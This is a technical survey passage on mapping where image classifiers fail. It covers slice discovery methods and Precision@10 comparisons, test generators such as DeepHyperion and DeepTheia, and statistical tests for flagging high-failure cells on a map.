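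The generator supplies both successes and failures, so this method can calculate a failure rate. But it divides the space only by distance from the centre, which produces shells. A thin 3 and a noisy 3 can lie at the same distance in opposite directions, and if the classifier fails only on thin digits, the shell combines those failures with images it classifies correctly. Cells that also recorded direction would separate them. Some changes also turned a 3 into what looked like an 8, a 1 or a 5. When the picture has become an 8, the classifier's new answer is correct, but the method counts it as a failure.

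### Testing whether a method finds known slices

Researchers usually test slice discovery on data in which they already know where a classifier fails. The most common score is Precision@10. For each slice the method finds, take the ten images it ranks as most likely to belong. Count the share of those ten that come from a given known slice, match each known slice with the found slice that has the highest share, and average the results:

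Precision@10 = (1/K) Σ_k max_j (number of the top ten images of slice j that belong to known slice k) / 10

K is the number of known slices. If there are two, and the best ten-image lists contain nine and six of their images, the score is 0.75. Images ranked below tenth don't affect the score, and returning many useless slices doesn't lower it.

Konforti and colleagues used this score to compare CB-SLICE with older methods. GEORGE projects the feature vectors to two dimensions and clusters each class separately. Spotlight searches for dense regions where the classifier's loss is high. HiBug2 describes the images with attributes and looks for combinations of attributes with many errors. K-means, the simplest baseline, assigns each image to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, also clusters in a two-dimensional embedding, as GEORGE does, but the comparison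 did not include it.

CB-SLICE works with a special kind of classifier, a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts properties with names, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then derives the label from them. The method takes only misclassified images and begins by finding the concepts that most affect the errors. For concept i it calculates

T_i = (1 − ĉ_i) · D(ŷ with c_i = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i · D(ŷ with c_i = 1 ‖ ŷ)

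where ĉ_i is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ the original distribution over labels, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. A concept gets a high value if setting it to absent or present would change the output a lot. CB-SLICE then fits a Gaussian mixture to the selected concepts, favouring slices whose images have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.

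The researchers used four data sets. Waterbirds shows land and water birds, with landbirds on water and waterbirds on land as the known slices. CelebA contains faces, and the known slices are blonde men and women with heavy makeup. In MetaShift, they are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. MNIST-Sum asks for the sum of two digits and has faults that the researchers planted for the pairs 1–1 and 2–2. These are the Precision@10 scores for models that learned the concepts first and the labels afterwards:

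| Data set | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE did best on three data sets and about as well as GEORGE on MetaShift. Its lead over Domino on Waterbirds is small by this score, but the share of the whole matched slice that comes from the known slice is 0.70 for CB-SLICE and 0.17 for Domino. Domino's ten top-ranked images mostly came from the known slice, but most of the other images in its slice did not.

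The comparison favours CB-SLICE in two ways. Its concepts already included the properties that define the known slices, such as the background in Waterbirds and hair colour in CelebA. It also considers only misclassified images. Where errors are concentrated in the known slices, ten of these images are more likely to come from those slices than ten chosen from the whole test set. Konforti and colleagues themselves suggest that excluding correctly classified images explains part of the advantage.

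That exclusion also makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate from a slice. The classifier labelled about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly, but every image in a CB-SLICE slice is an error, so someone looking only at the slice can't tell whether the classifier fails on 20% or 90% of such birds.

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* found a similar advantage in a small test on chest X-rays. It extends Domino with written reports and metadata, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers planted three faults: a false association between a disease and medical devices, a shortage of side-view images, and wrong labels. For each fault, they repeated the test 100 times, with 1,000 training and 300 test images each time, and recorded the slice with the highest Precision@10 out of up to five.

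| Information used | False association | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Images, reports and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| All errors as one group | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Using all three kinds of information together never gave the best result. Metadata's score of 0.91 is unsurprising because the metadata recorded the viewing direction that defined the fault. With wrong labels, more than half of the metadata runs produced no valid slice, and slices from images alone were no purer than the full set of errors. Clustering only the misclassified images more than doubled precision for most kinds of information, but this comes from a single run, which is weak evidence.

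The framework used PCA to reduce the dimensionality of its vectors. In another study of chest X-rays, Olesen and colleagues (2024) replaced PCA with a low-dimensional layer trained with supervision. Such a layer needs labelled data and can discard properties that its training task doesn't require.

Precision@10 does not measure whether a person can understand a slice. Johnson and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 participants, who saw 40 slices from two discovery algorithms and had to work out where an object detector failed. The slices helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but forming a correct hypothesis from a group of images remained difficult. Attaoui and colleagues, from the Luxembourg group, were more optimistic, citing their own earlier user study in which looking at five random images per cluster was enough for an analyst to identify the cause of failure.

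### Descriptions written by machines

Several methods now describe the slices automatically. Domino selects a text whose CLIP vector lies close to the slice. The chest X-ray framework compares the reports of misclassified patients with those of correctly classified patients from the same class, and picks words more typical of the errors. It found "tube" and "line" for the fault involving medical devices, and "portable" for wrong labels on frontal X-rays. "Portable" makes sense only to a reader who knows that portable machines usually take frontal images.

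Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried a newer form of this approach on photographs of dogs and military vehicles. They subtracted the class average from each test image's CLIP feature vector, so that the remainder would describe the surroundings more than the animal or vehicle. They then reduced each vector to ten numbers with UMAP and clustered the results with HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that allows clusters of different density. They gave ten images from each cluster to GPT-5 mini and asked for the five most important things the images had in common.

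On the dog images, the subtraction lowered the silhouette score for grouping by breed from 0.64 to −0.13, so breed no longer determined where an image lay, as intended. The method left 469 of the 887 test images (53%) unassigned and divided the rest into nine clusters with recognisable themes, such as puppies, snow or dogs lying on furniture. The classifier was about 90% accurate overall but 71% accurate on one cluster, which the language model described as having cluttered backgrounds and low resolution or blur.

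That cluster contains only 14 images, so its 71% accuracy reflects just four errors. The published accuracies imply that roughly half of all errors are among the unassigned images. Those images have a failure rate as a group, but the map doesn't show what they have in common.

In a further test, Alblas and colleagues altered every dog photograph with rain, snow, motion blur or one of two kinds of blackout, one of which used vertical bars. Accuracy fell to 38%, and the method sorted all the images into three clusters: rain and snow, vertical bars, and motion blur with the other blackout. The description of one cluster included "indoor", although its images did not consistently show indoor scenes.

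The method was less useful for military vehicles. When the researchers clustered 289 images cut from three videos, the clusters mostly matched the videos, a grouping they could have read from the file information. The classifier was only 44% accurate on one cluster of 57 images. The description of that cluster was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", and it did not mention the obviously poor image quality. When the researchers combined three vehicle data sets, with 2,197 images in total, most of the 22 clusters contained images from only one data set.

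Descriptions can be plausible but wrong. For one CelebA slice of misclassified women, Konforti and colleagues found that one tool's explanation was "native" and Domino's was "man". CB-SLICE takes its descriptions from the concepts the classifier itself predicts, so they are directly connected to the error. In MNIST-Sum, for example, they showed that the model misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2 and therefore output 5 instead of 6. But this only works for concept bottleneck models, and only if someone has supplied concepts that cover the fault.

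Another approach starts with descriptions of possible causes of failure and then tests them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to object detection and segmentation, in which a model must locate or outline objects instead of labelling the whole picture. A language model generates the descriptions, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits the description. The method keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

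Zhang and colleagues argue that a high error rate in a group can come from noisy grouping, so it doesn't prove a systematic fault. Their test measures the steepest rise in errors within any one group of objects with similar scores. Since a group may contain as few as five objects, the steepest of many slopes can be large by chance. They also describe a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05.

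To compare methods, the researchers built a benchmark of about 12,000 images in which experts defined 42 error slices and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking them. Their method reached a Precision@10 of 0.73 for detection, against 0.63 for the competing method. However, the benchmark is cleaner than real test data because the researchers replaced all predictions outside the defined slices with the correct answers. This removed isolated errors, which can interfere with detection and may be numerous in practice.

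### When to use a grid and when to use groups

A grid is the better choice when a developer will reuse the same cells, for example to compare two classifiers or to repeat a test after retraining. It also suits an illumination search because its cells are defined in advance, so an empty cell can serve as a target, whereas clusters exist only where there are already images. These advantages depend on having two axes that capture the fault and enough images to fill the relevant cells.

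Clusters or mixtures are more suitable when a tester has a fixed collection of images and doesn't know which properties matter, or when the fault depends on more properties than a grid can hold. To sort a few hundred errors by cause, a tester can reasonably start by clustering only the errors. Before deciding which cause to fix first, the tester should add the correctly classified images and calculate each group's error rate. Saving the cluster centres or mixture parameters lets the tester assign later images to the same groups and keep the rates comparable.

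## Filling the cells with real and generated images

An accurate classifier makes too few errors to map. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) needed 250 misclassified images of the digit 5 for *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, which examines why classifiers fail. The MNIST test set contained only 11, about 1.2% of its 892 fives. On a map of 625 cells, 11 errors can fill at most 11 cells. The researchers added 35 images from a test generator called DeepJanus and 204 from another called Sinvad, so 96% of the failures they studied were artificial. They had enough errors from a less accurate classifier of film reviews, which was right 88% of the time and misclassified 1,924 positive reviews.

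Photographs are even scarcer, since ImageNet has only 50 held-out images per class. A classifier with ResNet50's accuracy would get about nine of them wrong in a typical class. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore used the training images for their maps of real photographs. Classifiers usually make fewer errors on images they were trained on, so these maps probably understate ResNet50's failure rates on new photographs.

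The alternative is to generate images by slightly changing real ones with known labels and assuming that the labels still apply.

### The search loop

DeepHyperion fills its map with MAP-Elites, the illumination search by Mouret and Clune. In Zohdinasab and colleagues' version, the program works through these steps:

1. It draws a pool of real images with the same label. For each one, it computes the map coordinates and a fitness, which measures how close the classifier came to giving a wrong label.
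2. It places a starting population on the map. If several images belong in one cell, only the one closest to failure stays.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a slightly altered copy, or mutant, of the image there.
4. It runs the classifier on the mutant and computes the mutant's coordinates and fitness.
5. If the mutant's cell is empty, the mutant takes it. Otherwise the mutant replaces the occupant only if it is closer to failure.
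6. It goes back to step 3 until the time runs out.

The search spreads across the map because a mutant often lands in a different cell from its parent. Every filled cell is equally likely to be selected in step 3. A conventional search would keep selecting the images with the best fitness and could end up exploring only one kind of failure.

In their study of DeepHyperion-CS, Zohdinasab and colleagues drew 900 images of the digit five from the MNIST test set and kept 800 that were far apart on the map. The test set has only 892 fives, so the 900 must have included repeats if the published number is right. Keeping 800 of 900 changes little. The selection mattered more for the simulated self-driving car, where they kept 48 of 80 random roads. DeepTheia skips this selection and draws its 800 fives at random.

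The fitness of an image is the softmax value for the expected class minus the highest value for any other class:

fitness = p_expected − max p_other

It ranges from 1 to −1 and is negative when the classifier gets the image wrong, so the search tries to make it as low as possible. In this invented example, four images of a 5 compete for the same cell:

| Image | Softmax value for 5 | Highest other value | Fitness |
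|---|---|---|---|
| Present occupant | 0.70 | 0.20 (for 6) | 0.50 |
| Mutant A | 0.48 | 0.45 (for 6) | 0.03 |
| Mutant B | 0.30 | 0.60 (for 8) | −0.30 |
| Mutant C | 0.05 | 0.90 (for 8) | −0.85 |

Mutant A replaces the occupant. The classifier still labels A correctly, but only just, so another small change may cause an error. Mutant B then replaces A and is the first image in the cell that the classifier mislabels.

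DeepHyperion-CS does not let the fitness fall below −0.1, however badly the classifier fails, so B and mutant C tie and B stays. Without this limit, C would replace B. Zohdinasab and colleagues added it because they cared more about finding failures under different conditions than about making a known failure worse.

Because the search favours images close to failure, misbehaviour probabilities calculated from its mutants can differ from the classifier's failure rates on ordinary images.

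### Choosing parents by their record

Random selection spends many steps on images whose mutants never win a place. DeepHyperion-CS keeps a record of this in the form of a contribution score:

CS = (number of mutants that won a place) / (number of times selected)

An image that the program has selected four times and successfully mutated once has a score of 0.25. Images not yet selected start at 1, which gives them priority.

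In half of the steps, on average, the program still picks a parent at random. In the other half, it ranks the images by score and favours the higher ranks, with a preference strength of 1.5. Under the standard linear ranking formula, this makes the top image three times as likely to be selected as the bottom one. Across all steps, the ratio is 1.25 to 0.75, or about 1.7, so the preference is mild.

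Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion-CS with DeepHyperion in 30 one-hour runs for each pair of human-defined axes, counting the cells that contained at least one misclassified digit. DeepHyperion-CS found more than 200 such cells for every pair, but its lead over DeepHyperion varied greatly. With rotation and discontinuity as axes, it found over 120 more cells with failures, although the article's summary gives its largest lead as 100. It also filled almost twice as many cells overall. With discontinuity and boldness, the two tools produced similar maps.

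Much of the gain came from digits with rotation values below −60, a region that DeepHyperion had missed and that contained many failures. Such digits could exist, so the blank cells in that part of DeepHyperion's map were a shortcoming of its search. DeepHyperion-CS was still filling new cells when its one-hour run ended, so a longer run might have filled some of its blank cells too.

The 65% gain in efficiency also comes from the pair of rotation and discontinuity. It compares the areas under two curves of the number of cells with failures over time, so finding failures early increases it, as does finding many. Both versions overtook the other test generators within three minutes. DeepHyperion-CS then moved clearly ahead of DeepHyperion after three minutes with rotation and boldness, and after eight minutes with rotation and discontinuity.

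The driving experiments were harder to repeat because a simulated drive takes minutes, while a digit takes milliseconds. The researchers did 10 to 20 runs, each with ten hours of simulated time. DeepHyperion-CS found failures in more than ten cells on average for each pair of axes. Across the digit and driving experiments, it found failures in significantly more cells than DeepHyperion for five of the six pairs and filled significantly more cells for four.

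The researchers also checked whether the search found failures that the training images would not have revealed. These are the average numbers of cells with new failures on the digit maps:

| Axes | Cells with no training images | Cells where the classifier got every training image right |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity and boldness | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Rotation and boldness | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Rotation and discontinuity | 127.8 | 48.3 |

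The last column is more persuasive because real handwriting has these combinations of properties, and the training images showed no problem there. The middle column is harder to interpret because a combination that no training image has may be a gap in the training data or a distortion that no writer would produce. For the car, the search filled up to 200% more cells than the training data did.

### Changing a digit

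Changing random pixels would soon produce speckles instead of handwriting. DeepHyperion, DeepHyperion-CS and DeepTheia therefore convert each digit into a vector drawing, change the drawing and convert it back. A program called Potrace reduces the image to black and white, removes specks and traces the outline of the strokes with Bézier curves. A cubic Bézier curve runs from a start point P₀ to an end point P₃, and two control points pull it to one side or the other:

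B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t P₁ + 3(1 − t)t² P₂ + t³P₃

As t goes from 0 to 1, B(t) moves along the curve. If the program shifts P₁ by a distance d, each point on the curve moves by 3(1 − t)²t · d, which reaches its maximum of 4/9 of d at t = 1/3. In the DeepHyperion-CS experiments, the shifts were between 0.01 and 0.6. If one unit in the drawing is the width of a pixel, even the largest shift moves the edge of a stroke by only about a quarter of a pixel. A single mutation is barely visible, so the search has to accumulate many of them.

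The program rejects a mutant if it is identical to its parent after conversion back to pixels, or if its Euclidean distance from the original seed is 2 or more. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing four pixels from black to white reaches the limit, as does changing 100 pixels by 0.2 each. Because the program measures distance from the seed instead of the parent, small changes cannot add up without limit over many generations.

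### Changing a photograph

Nobody has a vector drawing of a pizza that would produce a convincing photograph. Zohdinasab and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a generator that learns to remove noise from images. During training, the program adds random noise to a picture, and a network learns to predict that noise by minimising

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, x_t is the noisy picture at step t, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise and subtracts the predicted noise step by step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture to save computation, and a text prompt steers the result.

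The researchers first adapted the generator to each class with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a diffusion model a particular subject. For each class, they trained it for 3,000 steps on all of the class's ImageNet training photographs and 200 pictures the generator had made from a prompt such as "A photo of pizza".

To mutate a photograph, DeepTheia passes it to the generator as a reference image, together with the prompt "A photo of pizza, best quality, extremely detailed" or the same prompt with "teddy" in place of "pizza". The RIVAL procedure keeps the new image close to the reference in style and content. The guidance scale, which controls how strictly the generator follows the prompt, was 5.

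These were the main settings for DeepTheia's searches:

| Setting | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting images | 800 fives from the test set | 100 per class from the training set |
| Time per run | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Number of runs | 10 | 10 |
| Image size | 28 × 28 | 224 × 224 |
| Mutation | Shift a point of the outline | 50 denoising steps |

Three hours of generation filled fewer cells than the real photographs did. With ResNet50 features, the searches filled an average of 146 cells for pizzas and 164 for teddies, while the training images filled 276 and 229, respectively. The searches started from only 100 photographs per class, and each mutation takes 50 passes through a large network.

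The prompt may also cause the search to miss some failures. "Best quality, extremely detailed" steers the generator towards sharp, well-lit pictures, but classifiers often get blurred or dark photographs wrong. A tester who suspects such a weakness should leave these words out or replace them with a description of the image flaw.

### Does the label survive?

DeepTheia gives every mutant the label of its seed. Zohdinasab and colleagues note that most test generators for image classifiers do the same, and they argue that naming the class in the prompt guarantees the right label. Their human study asked people whether the images in a cell look alike, not whether the labels are right. The images could look alike even if none of them still showed the labelled class, such as pizza.

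A mutation can turn a 5 into a legible 6, which the classifier may label correctly and still be recorded as misbehaving. This happened when Le Coz and colleagues' generator turned a 3 into an 8. A mutation can also produce a shape that isn't a digit and so has no correct label.

Even a small share of generated images that no longer match their labels can make up a large share of the recorded failures, because the classifier is counted as wrong when it reads them correctly. Suppose a search generates 1,000 mutants of fives. The classifier misreads 50 that are still fives, and another 20 have become clear sixes, which it reads as 6. The label is right for 98% of the mutants, but 20 of the 70 recorded failures, or 29%, are false. The validity rate for all generated images can therefore be high even when the rate for the failures is low.

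The fitness function makes this worse. A 5 that has become a perfect 6 gets a fitness close to −1, better than almost any genuine failure, so without a limit it would replace genuine failures on the map. DeepHyperion-CS sets a limit of −0.1, which stops a false failure from replacing a genuine one already in the cell. A false failure can still fill an empty cell or replace a correctly labelled image.

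The evidence for digits is encouraging but indirect. Zohdinasab and colleagues chose DeepJanus and Sinvad for their study of explanations partly because earlier research found that these two produced the highest share of valid images with the right label. DeepJanus represents digits in the same way as DeepHyperion, which suggests that moving points on an outline is a fairly safe way to alter them, and the distance limit is a further safeguard. The published description of DeepTheia mentions no such limit for photographs, so repeated mutations could take an image of a pizza a long way from the original.

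Real digits can also be ambiguous. In the same study, the researchers discussed a misclassified 5 from MNIST whose upper part was so round and closed that it resembled a 9. A fair check would therefore show people a mix of real and generated images, without labels, and ask what each one depicts. The tester could then remove any generated failure that most people did not assign to the seed's class. Checking only the failures would take much less work than checking every image, but the tester would then need to estimate how many of the unchecked mutants are invalid before calculating a failure rate.

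### Searching a latent space directly

Other test generators search the latent space of a generative model. They do not target particular cells, but a tester can place the images they generate on a failure map afterwards.

Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich used a conditional variational autoencoder in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, 16 for traffic signs, and the decoder turns these numbers and a class label back into an image. Because the label is a separate input, the researchers can change the numbers while keeping the label set to "stop sign", for example.

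Their method draws a random point z in the latent space and looks for a small shift δ that makes the classifier fail on the decoded image. It repeats this step 20 times:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L)

L is the classifier's loss, which is high when it gives the expected class a low probability, and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The step size α is 0.05, and the method keeps every entry of δ between −0.5 and 0.5. These are the failure rates with and without the search:

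| Classifier | Random points | After the search | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 times |
| Digits, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 times |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 7.78% | 75.87% | 10 times |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 times |

The largest increases were for the classifiers that rarely failed on random points. After a 75-fold increase, SpinalNet still labelled about three quarters of the images correctly. The method is fast, taking about 5 milliseconds per traffic sign. It needs access to the classifier's weights to calculate the gradient, whereas DeepHyperion needs only the softmax output.

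The failure rate depends heavily on how far the search may move. Ten steps of 0.05 can only reach 0.5, so raising the limit on δ from 0.5 to 1 made no difference, and the rate for traffic signs stayed at about 67%. With 40 steps, raising the limit increased the rate from 78% to 97%. Drawing the starting points from a wider range also increased the failure rate, even without a search. At two standard deviations from the centre, it was 33%. Speth and colleagues acknowledge that points far from the centre can decode into unrealistic images, so the generator may have caused some of these failures.

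They also tested the method on a planted fault by training traffic sign classifiers with wrong labels for images that were bright around the edges. For one sign and the most heavily affected classifier, about 1,200 of 2,000 images from the search were bright around the edges, only modestly more than the roughly 1,000 from random sampling. Clustering the failures of a less affected classifier was more informative, because one cluster lay close to the average latent position of images with the planted fault.

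The method can only produce images that the autoencoder has learned to generate. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the reconstructions were so blurred that the researchers could not test a classifier.

In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues tried to cover the latent space rather than find the most direct path to a failure. They used combinatorial testing, which selects a small set of tests that includes every combination of a few settings. For example, three latent numbers, each divided into low, medium and high, have 27 possible combinations, but nine well-chosen images can include every pair of values. On a map with any two of these numbers as axes, every cell would then contain an image. CIT4DNN can also restrict the search to parts of the latent space that produce rare inputs. The paper reported more diverse tests than earlier generators produced and more success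 in finding failures on rare inputs.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) introduced LATTE, which moves an image through the latent space towards an example of another class. To test a classifier, it might take one step from an 8 towards a particular 9 and decode the result. It repeats this with many examples from different classes. The idea is that classifiers are least certain in the regions between classes.

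Those are also the regions where the true label is most likely to change. With a single classifier, LATTE counts a failure whenever the prediction for the new image differs from the prediction for the original, without establishing the true label. It therefore counts a failure even if the classifier misreads the original and gets the new image right. Duan and colleagues treat each change as a sign of instability, not necessarily an error. They found that, across five data sets and ten networks, LATTE exposed more failures than earlier latent-space methods, including CIT4DNN and Sinvad, for the same number of tests. A tester would have to label LATTE's images before using them in a failure map.

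*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a method that deals with the label more directly. Detect uses the image generator StyleGAN, in which a single number often controls one visible property, and changes one number at a time. For a classifier that looks for glasses, it might alter the glasses, the eyebrows or the light. If the classifier's score shifts markedly, Detect uses a vision-language model to determine whether the altered property matters to the task. A large shift is a fault if only the eyebrows changed, because the correct label is still the same. If the glasses changed, the correct label may have changed too, so Detect searches for images close to the point where the prediction flips and uses the vision-language model to label them again.

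Judging whether each change preserves the label avoids having to assume that it does, but the judgement can also be wrong. StyleGAN's numbers also don't fully separate properties. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 0.75 for how well they do, and removing the glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows. Where the separation works, a tester learns which visible change caused the failure, which a cell on learned axes does not show.

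## Estimating the failure probability of each cell and marking regions

A cell's misbehaviour probability is the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, so it doesn't show how many images the cell contains. A cell with one failure out of one image and a cell with 200 failures out of 200 images both score 100% and get the same colour.

### The interval around a cell's rate

In the DeepHyperion study, Zohdinasab and colleagues allowed for small counts by calculating a Wilson confidence interval for each cell. Suppose k of the n images in a cell fail, so that the observed rate is p̂ = k/n, and call the true failure probability p. If the images are independent draws, p̂ has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The simplest interval puts p̂ in place of the unknown p, but for 8 failures out of 8 the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. Wilson's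 interval instead contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

When every image in a cell fails, the lower bound simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). With only one image the bound is 0.21, so a single failure gives very little information about the cell.

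Zohdinasab and colleagues marked a cell with a dark border if its estimate was above 0.8 and its lower bound above 0.65. They used the same rule for DeepTheia. At 95% confidence, it works out as follows:

| Failures | Images | Estimate | Lower bound | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.646 | No |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.676 | Yes |
| 12 | 13 | 0.92 | 0.667 | Yes |
| 17 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.640 | No |
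| 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.699 | Yes |

No cell with fewer than eight images can qualify. In cells with 39 or more images, any estimate above 0.8 also has a lower bound above 0.65, so only the estimate matters. The eight-image minimum depends on the confidence level, which the researchers did not state. At 90% confidence, six failures out of six would be enough, while at 99% a cell would need 13 out of 13.

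The published maps combine several runs, which can be done by averaging the runs' failure rates or by pooling their counts. Suppose one run puts a single image in a cell and it fails, while another run puts 100 there and 10 fail. Averaging the two rates gives 55%, but pooling the counts gives 11 failures out of 101, or about 11%. Pooling avoids giving a run with one image as much influence as a run with 100. The DeepHyperion maps show averages over runs, and the study does not explain how the interval was combined.

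On the digit maps, the rule marked several areas, including thin digits that lean left. For the simulated car, it marked a clear region when the axes were the car's position in its lane and the variation in its steering, but not when they were the number of turns in the road and the sharpness of the tightest one.

### Markings that arise by chance

A map has hundreds of cells, so some will pass the rule by luck. Suppose 300 cells contain the same number of images each, and the classifier fails at the same rate everywhere, so there are no high-failure regions to find. With eight images per cell, the rule marks a cell only if the classifier fails on all eight. At a failure rate of 0.5, the probability of this is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, so the rule marks about one cell. With 20 images per cell, the classifier has to fail on at least 18.

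| Failure rate in every cell | Expected marks, 8 images per cell | Expected marks, 20 images per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 62 |
| 0.90 | 129 | 203 |

When the failure rate is 0.8 in every cell, the rule marks about 50 of the 300 small cells. These marks are correct in the sense that the failure rate there is above 0.65. They are misleading because the other 250 cells are just as bad, and a reader will take a dark border to mean that a cell differs from its surroundings. Zohdinasab and colleagues found something similar when they built the weakened digit classifier's DeepTheia map from its own features, and the rule marked most of the filled cells.

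The last row shows the opposite error. If the true failure rate is 0.9, the rule misses about 57% of cells with eight images and about a third of cells with 20.

Zohdinasab and colleagues define a region as one or more adjacent cells with a high failure probability. Adjacency is stronger evidence when fewer cells are marked. In the example with a uniform failure rate of 0.8 and eight images per cell, a marked cell with four filled neighbours has a 52% chance of touching another marked cell. At a uniform rate of 0.5, the chance is under 2%, so two adjacent marks would be much harder to explain by chance.

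### Comparing a cell with the rest of the map

The marking rule uses fixed thresholds and ignores the base failure rate. To check whether a cell is worse than the rest of the map, a tester can use the test in *FreaAI* (2021), a tool that searches test data for slices with poor accuracy. The test compares the number of correct answers in a slice with the number expected in a random subset of the same size.

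In a map of 1,000 images with 50 failures, one cell might contain 8 images, 4 of which fail. The probability of getting four or more failures when drawing eight images at random from this map without replacement is 0.0003, according to the hypergeometric distribution. DeepHyperion's rule would not mark the cell because its estimated failure probability is only 50%, though that is ten times the failure rate of the whole map.

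A p-value of 0.0003 is weaker evidence if the tester has looked at 300 cells. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of cells, which gives 0.00017, so the cell is not marked. This keeps the chance of any false mark on the map below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the cells from lowest to highest p-value, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no greater than k × 0.05/300, and marks every cell up to that rank. If two other cells have p-values of 0.0003 or lower, the threshold at rank three is 0.0005 and all three are marked. The procedure limits the expected share of false marks among all marks to 5%, which suits a tester who plans to inspect each marked cell.

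*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compared these corrections on census data with α-investing, which tests slices in sequence and allows more error after each discovery. Benjamini–Hochberg and α-investing both detected more of the real problems than Bonferroni. However, α-investing benefits from testing the most suspicious slices first, and a grid does not provide that order.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee can fail under some kinds of dependence between tests, and cells that contain variants of the same images are dependent. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version holds under any dependence, but its thresholds are about 6.3 times stricter for 300 cells. *SubROC* (2025), which finds subgroups where a binary classifier performs unusually, uses this correction. It searches for subgroups in one part of the data and tests them on the other, against 1,000 random subsets with the same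 size and class balance. As with Domino's slices, fresh images also give a less biased failure rate for a cell that the tester chose because its rate was high.

### Testing adjacent cells together

A weakness that covers several cells may not be detectable in any one of them. Suppose 300 cells hold ten images each, the base failure rate is 5%, and four cells that form a square have three failures each. Three failures in one cell give a p-value of 0.012, and three or four of the 300 cells would have at least that many by chance. Together, the four cells have 12 failures in 40 images, and the probability of 12 or more at the base rate is about 1 in 2.7 million.

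But the tester could have drawn any of the 105,625 rectangles in a 25 × 25 grid. Multiplying the probability by that number gives 0.039, so this square would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for every rectangle. That correction is stricter than necessary, because most of the rectangles overlap and their results are closely related.

Spatial scan statistics deal with the overlap directly. They came into use in disease surveillance, where the task is to find places with unusually many cases. For a region with c failures among n images, on a map with C failures among N images, the score compares two explanations, a separate failure rate inside the region and one rate for the whole map:

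score = ℓ(c, n) + ℓ(C − c, N − n) − ℓ(C, N)

where ℓ(c, n) = c ln(c/n) + (n − c) ln(1 − c/n)

In the example, a single cell with three failures scores 3.3 and the square scores 13.3. The test then works through these steps:

1. It calculates the score of every rectangle whose failure rate is higher inside than outside, and records the highest score on the map.
2. It shuffles the outcomes "right" and "wrong" among all the images, leaves the images in their cells, and finds the highest score again.
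3. It repeats the shuffle, for example 999 times.
4. The p-value is the share of maps, counting the original, whose highest score is at least as high as the original's.

Each shuffled map goes through the same search as the real one, so the p-value already accounts for searching all the rectangles. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) uses this approach to look for biased subgroups and notes that it multiplies the running time by the number of shuffled data sets. For a failure map, this adds little computation because the classifier doesn't have to run again. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015) describes several hundred shuffles as typical and found that such tests perform almost as well as a test that uses the true distribution of scores under chance.

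*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) applies the same kind of score to a binary classifier's predictions for people who move through different parts of a city. The failing region need not be a rectangle either. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) explains that some scoring functions have a property that lets a program find the best of all possible subsets in linear instead of exponential time. On a map, the cells in that subset might not be adjacent, so a tester would have to add adjacency as a constraint.

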